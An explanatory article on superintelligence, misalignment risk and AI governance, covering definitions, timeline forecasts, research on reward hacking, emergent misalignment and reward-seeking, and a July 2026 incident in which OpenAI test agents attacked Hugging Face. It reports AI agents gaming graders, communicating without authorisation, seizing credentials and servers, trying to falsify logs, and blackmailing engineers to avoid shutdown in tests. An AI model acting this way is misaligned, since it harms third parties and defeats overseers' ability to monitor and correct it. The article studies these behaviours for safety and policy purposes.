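# Misalignment risk and the governance of superintelligent AI

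## What superintelligence, misalignment and governance mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. Many people inside those companies, and many of their critics, fear that a superintelligent system might pursue goals nobody intended. They also fear that it might do exactly what its owners ask and upend work and politics in the process. Governance of superintelligent AI means the rules, laws and agreements people use to try to reduce both dangers.

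### The basic terms

A superintelligent system could, for example, design a drug and prove a hard theorem in one afternoon, and do both better than leading specialists could in years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work. One such system could, for example, do the work of both a competent accountant and a competent programmer. Nobody has settled how wide that range must be or which people the AI must match.

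Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, by means they would accept. For example, an aligned coding agent that cannot fix a bug reports that it has failed. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. Cases like this have already occurred, and most are not catastrophic, because an operator who notices can restore the tests and switch the agent off. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This would happen if an agent copied itself onto servers that nobody could trace and kept working there.

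Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. A model might plan the training experiments for its successor, which then plans better ones. The closest available measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, which spent eleven weeks inside the AI developer Anthropic studying the company. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, so people are still involved. Both figures are uncertain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's plausible range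 for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand specialised chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need 26 days for it. Regulators like the measure because a run of that size needs too much hardware to hide easily, and because a number is easier to write into law than a term like "dangerous".

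### "Super intelligence" in Washington

Since September 2026, American officials have also used "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. On September 22, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later, the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new documents where they used to write "artificial intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, says the phrase was already a term of art when the administration adopted it.

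For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI". It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, including a film-recommendation engine. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the reach of federal law, though the president's science adviser had until November 28 to propose a new statutory definition.

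That adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington opposes any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", MeriTalk reported. Kratsios meant all AI, including the products on sale today, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI of any strength. Readers who know the older, stricter meaning, AI more capable than the best humans, could easily think he was talking only about systems that do not exist.

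### How developers make a frontier model

Developers make a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability, in two main stages. They begin with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose parameters start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens of text and code, predicting each next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Predicting text well requires a good deal of information about what the text describes, so the pretrained network encodes much of chemistry and programming as well as grammar. The second stage, reinforcement learning, gives the network a consistent tendency to be useful, which it lacks after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the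 attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers choose what scores well, but nobody writes a goal into the model at either stage, and it acquires whatever tendencies happen to earn high scores.

The second stage has become more important. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 percent. These kinds of gains came largely without larger training runs, so a regulator who tracked only the size of those runs would have missed much of the progress.

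### From Good's proviso to an inspecting authority

Concern about losing control of thinking machines predates the technology. In 1951 Alan Turing argued that such machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of the concern's history. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could overtake people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known lines, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one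 of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Even if a machine can design a better one, Good's intelligence explosion could stall because each improvement is harder than the last or because chips for experiments run short. In its work at Anthropic, METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the coming year. Good also left open who should ensure that the machine is docile, and how.

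The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that human fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. A machine with almost any final goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. If the first such machine had a long enough lead, nobody could correct it afterwards, so its designers would have to solve the control problem before building it. Bostrom also saw an institutional problem, which is that projects racing one another will skimp on safety.

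Nine years later, OpenAI, which was building such systems, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or compute, and would find these projects partly by tracking compute and electricity. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. The leading developers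 might also agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

The three also explained why they did not propose stopping development. They argued that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year, that the number of builders is growing, and that halting them all would take something like global surveillance, which might fail anyway. This reasoning is somewhat at odds with their own plan, because an authority able to find and inspect every large project would already have much of what it needs to halt one.

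### What governance covers, and what it leaves to engineers

Company rules bind only the firm that writes them. Rodriguez reports, for instance, that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. Laws bind every firm in a jurisdiction, and can require developers to publish their safety plans, for example. Technical limits restrict the computing itself, such as a cap on the compute that anyone may use in a single training run. Agreements between states extend such limits to places that one country's law does not reach.

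Technical alignment research tries to change what a model is disposed to do, which none of these instruments does. It studies what to reward in training, how to interpret a model's internal workings, and how to tell when a model is deceiving its testers. OpenAI's founders listed it separately in 2023, as an open research question.

Governance needs alignment research because a law requiring superintelligence to be safe can't be followed or enforced while engineers don't know how to build a safe system or tell whether a given model is safe. Regulators could then only slow the work or forbid it. Alignment research also needs governance, because a good alignment method protects nobody if a hurried developer skips it, and finding the method takes time that competing firms have little reason to allow. Alignment also can't settle whose intentions a system should serve. A superintelligence that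 perfectly obeyed one company or one government would be aligned but still pose a political problem.

### How much time there may be

A treaty takes longer to adopt than a company policy, so the choice of governance instrument depends on when superintelligence might arrive. Current forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and much of that range exists because forecasters are predicting different events.

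Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence would be more capable than both. Full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it was too early to say AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

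Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, defines AGI more strictly than Legg does. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes remarks from January 2026 in which Hassabis said AGI must have every human cognitive capability, up to inventing something like general relativity, as well as physical skill. He put it five to ten years away. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If his definition has not changed, he expects AGI by the stricter definition at about the time Legg expects it by the looser one. Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, agrees with the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

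The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's report. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a near-doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone has sped progress up by about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that speedup less than a 4 percent chance. But outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's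 No Time*, accepts the direction of the update and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

Larger panels forecast much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, is 2047.

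The newest round of the longest-running survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. Its respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The 2023 round, analysed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had put a similar milestone at 2047. But when asked about automating every occupation, the 2024 respondents answered 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could reflect careful judgment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys. Only about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably contains too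 few people from frontier companies. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023.

Recent experience supports the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Still, eighteen months of benchmark results are weak evidence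 about a threshold nobody has crossed, and forecasts have been too early before. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

The IAEA was founded in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear weapons. An authority for superintelligence that took as long, counting from now, would open in 2038. That is before the median dates in both surveys but about ten years after the date Hassabis expects. If the AI Futures Project is right, the only measures that would matter are those already in force and those that a few companies and governments could adopt within months. Later dates would leave time for treaties and the inspection methods they need. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so an effective limit on its pace would allow more time for slower measures.

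## How misalignment arises and what AI systems have done so far

The argument that a superintelligent system would probably be misaligned starts from the way developers train AI today. It has five steps:

1. Training rewards a proxy. Developers want good work, but they can reward only what a grader can score, such as code that passes its tests.
2. Models learn to exploit the proxy when raising the score is easier than doing the work.
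3. The habit generalises, so a model behaves badly in situations where training never rewarded it for doing so.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more access, more resources and continued operation, so a model with an unintended goal has reason to seek them.
5. Greater capability lets such a model do more damage and makes the fault harder to detect.

Researchers can run experiments to test the claims about training. The claims about resources and damage are harder to test safely. The best evidence on them comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

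### Rewarding the score

In reinforcement learning, the behaviour that scores best is not always the behaviour the developer intended. About ten years ago, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same bonus targets forever, because the targets gave points whether or not it finished the race. Researchers call scoring well in an unintended way "reward hacking".

Current agents do the same thing with more skill. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. The agent found a flaw in the test set-up, obtained the original and submitted a copy, which earned a high reward and so reinforced the cheating. OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as they progressed. The company says it has patched the vast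 majority of the hacks it has seen, but that cheating can be hard to distinguish from legitimate shortcuts, which users sometimes want an intelligent agent to find.

A model that cheats on many tasks may have learned only a collection of tricks. It would be more worrying if the model had learned a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is called reward-seeking. It is difficult to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

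*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards or on what it believes its developer wants. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another version on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both versions a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

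Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 other coding tests, the model's tendency to do what the grader rewards also tended to rise during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

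These copies of o3 were not the product that OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues explain why safety training may not remove reward-seeking. Safety training also uses graders, and a model that correctly predicts what the safety grader will reward gets the highest score, so the algorithm has nothing to correct.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

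*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a well-known experiment on whether training a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in others. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not have this effect. The model had apparently learned from the intent behind the examples as well as their content.

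Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and also produced it with other kinds of bad training examples, including wrong advice on health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the only training signal is a score.

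The team then looked for a cause inside the model and found an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a similar experiment on a smaller open model. Blocking a persona-related structure during the harmful training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text, and that training can more easily shift it toward a worse character than teach it a single bad habit.

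This kind of misalignment can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues removed it with about 200 harmless examples. Also, no developer trains a product solely on sabotage. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which mixes in a lot of benign material.

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point, because it happens in ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about certain hacks and then trained it on coding tasks that those hacks could beat. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and, when the researchers had it write code for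 detecting reward hacks, tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. In training runs where the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned elsewhere, for example in a fictional scenario where it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

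Both teams also found that if the prompt during training says reward hacking is acceptable, the model still cheats but doesn't become broadly misaligned. Misalignment seems to spread because the model associates cheating with being bad, and the prompt breaks that association. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking favorably. The model then praised reward hacking in conversation and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on their scale against 0.25 to 0.36. The model's professed beliefs were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change it.

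The evidence that habits generalise is good but uneven. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the permissive prompts. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The effect varies with the model, the mix of training data and even the wording of a prompt, and developers can't yet predict it reliably before a training run.

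### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up habits from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

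In the basic experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, including one planted to cheat in every round, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

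Vaid suggests that the agents took the "accepted" label as permission. The shared file also showed them a method that worked, which was useful in a task where every correct solution failed. It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

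The results differed by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in some settings. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a developer who tests a model only on its own could badly underestimate how much it will cheat in a team.

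### Alignment training that carries over

Good behaviour can generalise as well. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's older models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on answers that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3 percent.

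The best results came from training the model on examples in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, which looked nothing like the test. The model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero, using one twenty-eighth of the data needed for a similar result with test-like examples. The model also did better on a separate automated audit. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

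Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from a gap in training. Most of the safety examples had been ordinary chats, so when the model was given tools and placed in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test it behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. They also warn that training directly on a test can improve the score without improving the model much elsewhere, and the developer then loses a way to find the remaining faults.

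These were older models in invented scenarios, but Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers therefore can't predict how far good habits will spread, just as they can't with bad ones.

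### Why almost any goal makes access useful

Bostrom argues that an AI can have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a desire for power. An agent asked to find a document would do better with more permissions and computing time, and it would fail if somebody switched it off halfway through. The same is true of an agent asked to win a game.

This is a claim about what would be useful, and a model might not act on it. To do so, the model has to identify the option and be able to take it, and the extra access has to be worth the trouble. It usually isn't when the task is easy and the tools are adequate. The argument applies best to a capable agent with plenty of time and a task it cannot finish by permitted means. OpenAI accidentally created those conditions in July 2026.

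### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task tells an agent to find and use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part. OpenAI had left off many of its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet.

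The agents found ways around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part.

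The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that they wanted to steal the answers. But Wijk and colleagues, three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research whom OpenAI gave access to the agents' records, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. The agents had also read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so several days of hacking could not have raised their scores.

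OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four causes:

- **Reward hacking.** The agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task. Similar cheating had grown more common during the research model's training, where it had sometimes earned a reward.
- **Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.** The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to find the board and join in.
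- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes that others generalised from this and looked for ways to collaborate when they were supposed to be alone.
- **Agents adopting goals from one another.** One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

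Some agents refused. A few called what was happening on the board clearly unethical and left, and some argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident supports the part of the argument about access and resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. No developer had given them that goal. The agents showed much less interest in continuing to run. Many volunteered for experiments that would probably make their task fail, or end their run, if the results might help the others.

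The agents did limited harm. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that this data included source code. The agents also obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal services, used other organisations' accounts as staging points, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

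OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, but the warning did not lead to an adequate response. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

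### Other incidents, and the problem of detection

OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" resulting from a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. The scale was unusual, but agents from other companies have misbehaved in similar ways. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had just reported models escaping containment. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, agents took "sustained action against real people" beyond the scope of their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

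METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the most systematic list of its kind, contains 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from published documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its authority and took a step to avoid detection or hide what it had done. In five, the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

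The list can't show how often AI agents misbehave. METR chose the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests, and otherwise relied mostly on what companies decided to publish. Worse incidents may have gone unreported or undetected. On the other hand, METR left out tests designed to provoke misalignment. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

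That may not last. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale successes in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says no attempt it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning text, which made the investigation much easier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use.

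### The case against the argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes that intelligence by itself makes a machine want to preserve itself. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. They argued that nothing comparable to natural selection has shaped AI, so a machine will have no such drive unless somebody builds one in. A common objection is that even a harmless task gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun answered in a public debate the same year that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

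LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't imply a survival instinct, and the agents that sacrificed their own runs in July 2026 are good evidence for this. But he assumes that designers choose the goal, and in current training they choose only a grader. A model also starts by imitating text written by people, who do have a survival instinct. That is enough to explain why Anthropic's older models resorted to blackmail when facing shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this behaviour a good deal with stories about better-behaved AIs, which suggests that it was closer to a learned script than to a deep drive, but a script can still do harm when the model has real tools. LeCun also expects other designs, with explicit objectives, to replace today's language models. The argument about training would then need revising, but engineers would still have to write an objective that captures what people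 want, and if they wrote a bad one, the system would again pursue a proxy.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. New methods can appear quickly, but useful products take longer and adoption takes longer still, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators want evidence of safety. They argue that slow adoption also limits the danger from misalignment, because nobody will put an AI in charge of something important before it has proved reliable in less important work, and a system that badly misunderstands its instructions will fail there first, where it does little harm. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They would rather make society resilient through defences outside the model, such as monitoring,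 access limits and better cybersecurity, than depend on making every model safe or restricting who may build one.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the view that defences can help. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own.

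Slow adoption is less reassuring. The model that caused most of the damage was an internal research system that no customer had adopted, and Hugging Face had no say in whether to trust it. A developer can run thousands of agents long before any hospital or bank has approved one. If those agents are also speeding up AI research, slow adoption in the wider economy does little to limit them.

A misaligned system may fail early and do little harm if it misunderstands its instructions, but a reward-seeking model can understand them perfectly well. It behaves properly wherever it expects a grader to reward that, so a good record in low-stakes work is weaker evidence of what it would do when nobody is checking. Defences also help only if somebody uses them, and OpenAI already had effective monitors but had not applied them to this test. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity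 in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### From present models to superintelligence

Models available in 2026 cheat on tasks, sometimes deceiving people or automatic graders in the process, and training can make them cheat more. In at least one training run that included no safety training, a model gave more weight to the grader's preferences as the run went on. These findings do not depend on any forecast.

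None of these experiments or incidents has shown a model with a stable, long-term goal of its own that it hides from its developers and pursues across many situations. The Hugging Face agents come closest in scale, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was to fool the automatic scorer, never a person. METR looked at whether agents could keep running without permission and judged that surviving a determined effort to shut them down was well beyond the abilities it had observed.

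For the argument about superintelligence to hold, reward-seeking or some other unintended goal would also have to survive safety training and extend beyond the task at hand, and the system would have to be capable enough to defeat the people and monitors trying to correct it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek reward as an end in itself, or to keep training from removing some other goal. The second possibility is much closer to what Bostrom feared, but their experiment cannot distinguish it from the first.

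More capable models could also be easier to align, since they may better understand what people want and why. Claude Opus 5.5 is an encouraging example, because all 84 of its reports were honest. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and in a study by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

This uncertainty matters more for some policies than for others. The incidents of 2026 justify monitoring agents closely and investigating when they misbehave, even if superintelligence is impossible. A limit on AI capabilities is harder to justify from those incidents alone, because the case for it depends much more on whether the faults in today's models will persist and grow.

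## Harms to society that even obedient AI could cause

Even if alignment were solved, AI could still harm society. The owner of an obedient AI system can use it to replace employees, rule without other people's consent or attack a hospital's computers. Ordinary people may also lose political influence along with their jobs, even if nobody plans it. These harms have different causes, so a rule that reduces one may fail to reduce another, or make it worse.

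### Paid work and labour's share of income

An employer gives a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply than a worker. The worker has to find other work, and the money that paid the wage goes to the machine's owner or to customers through lower prices. If this happens to enough tasks at once, workers as a group receive a smaller share of what the economy produces.

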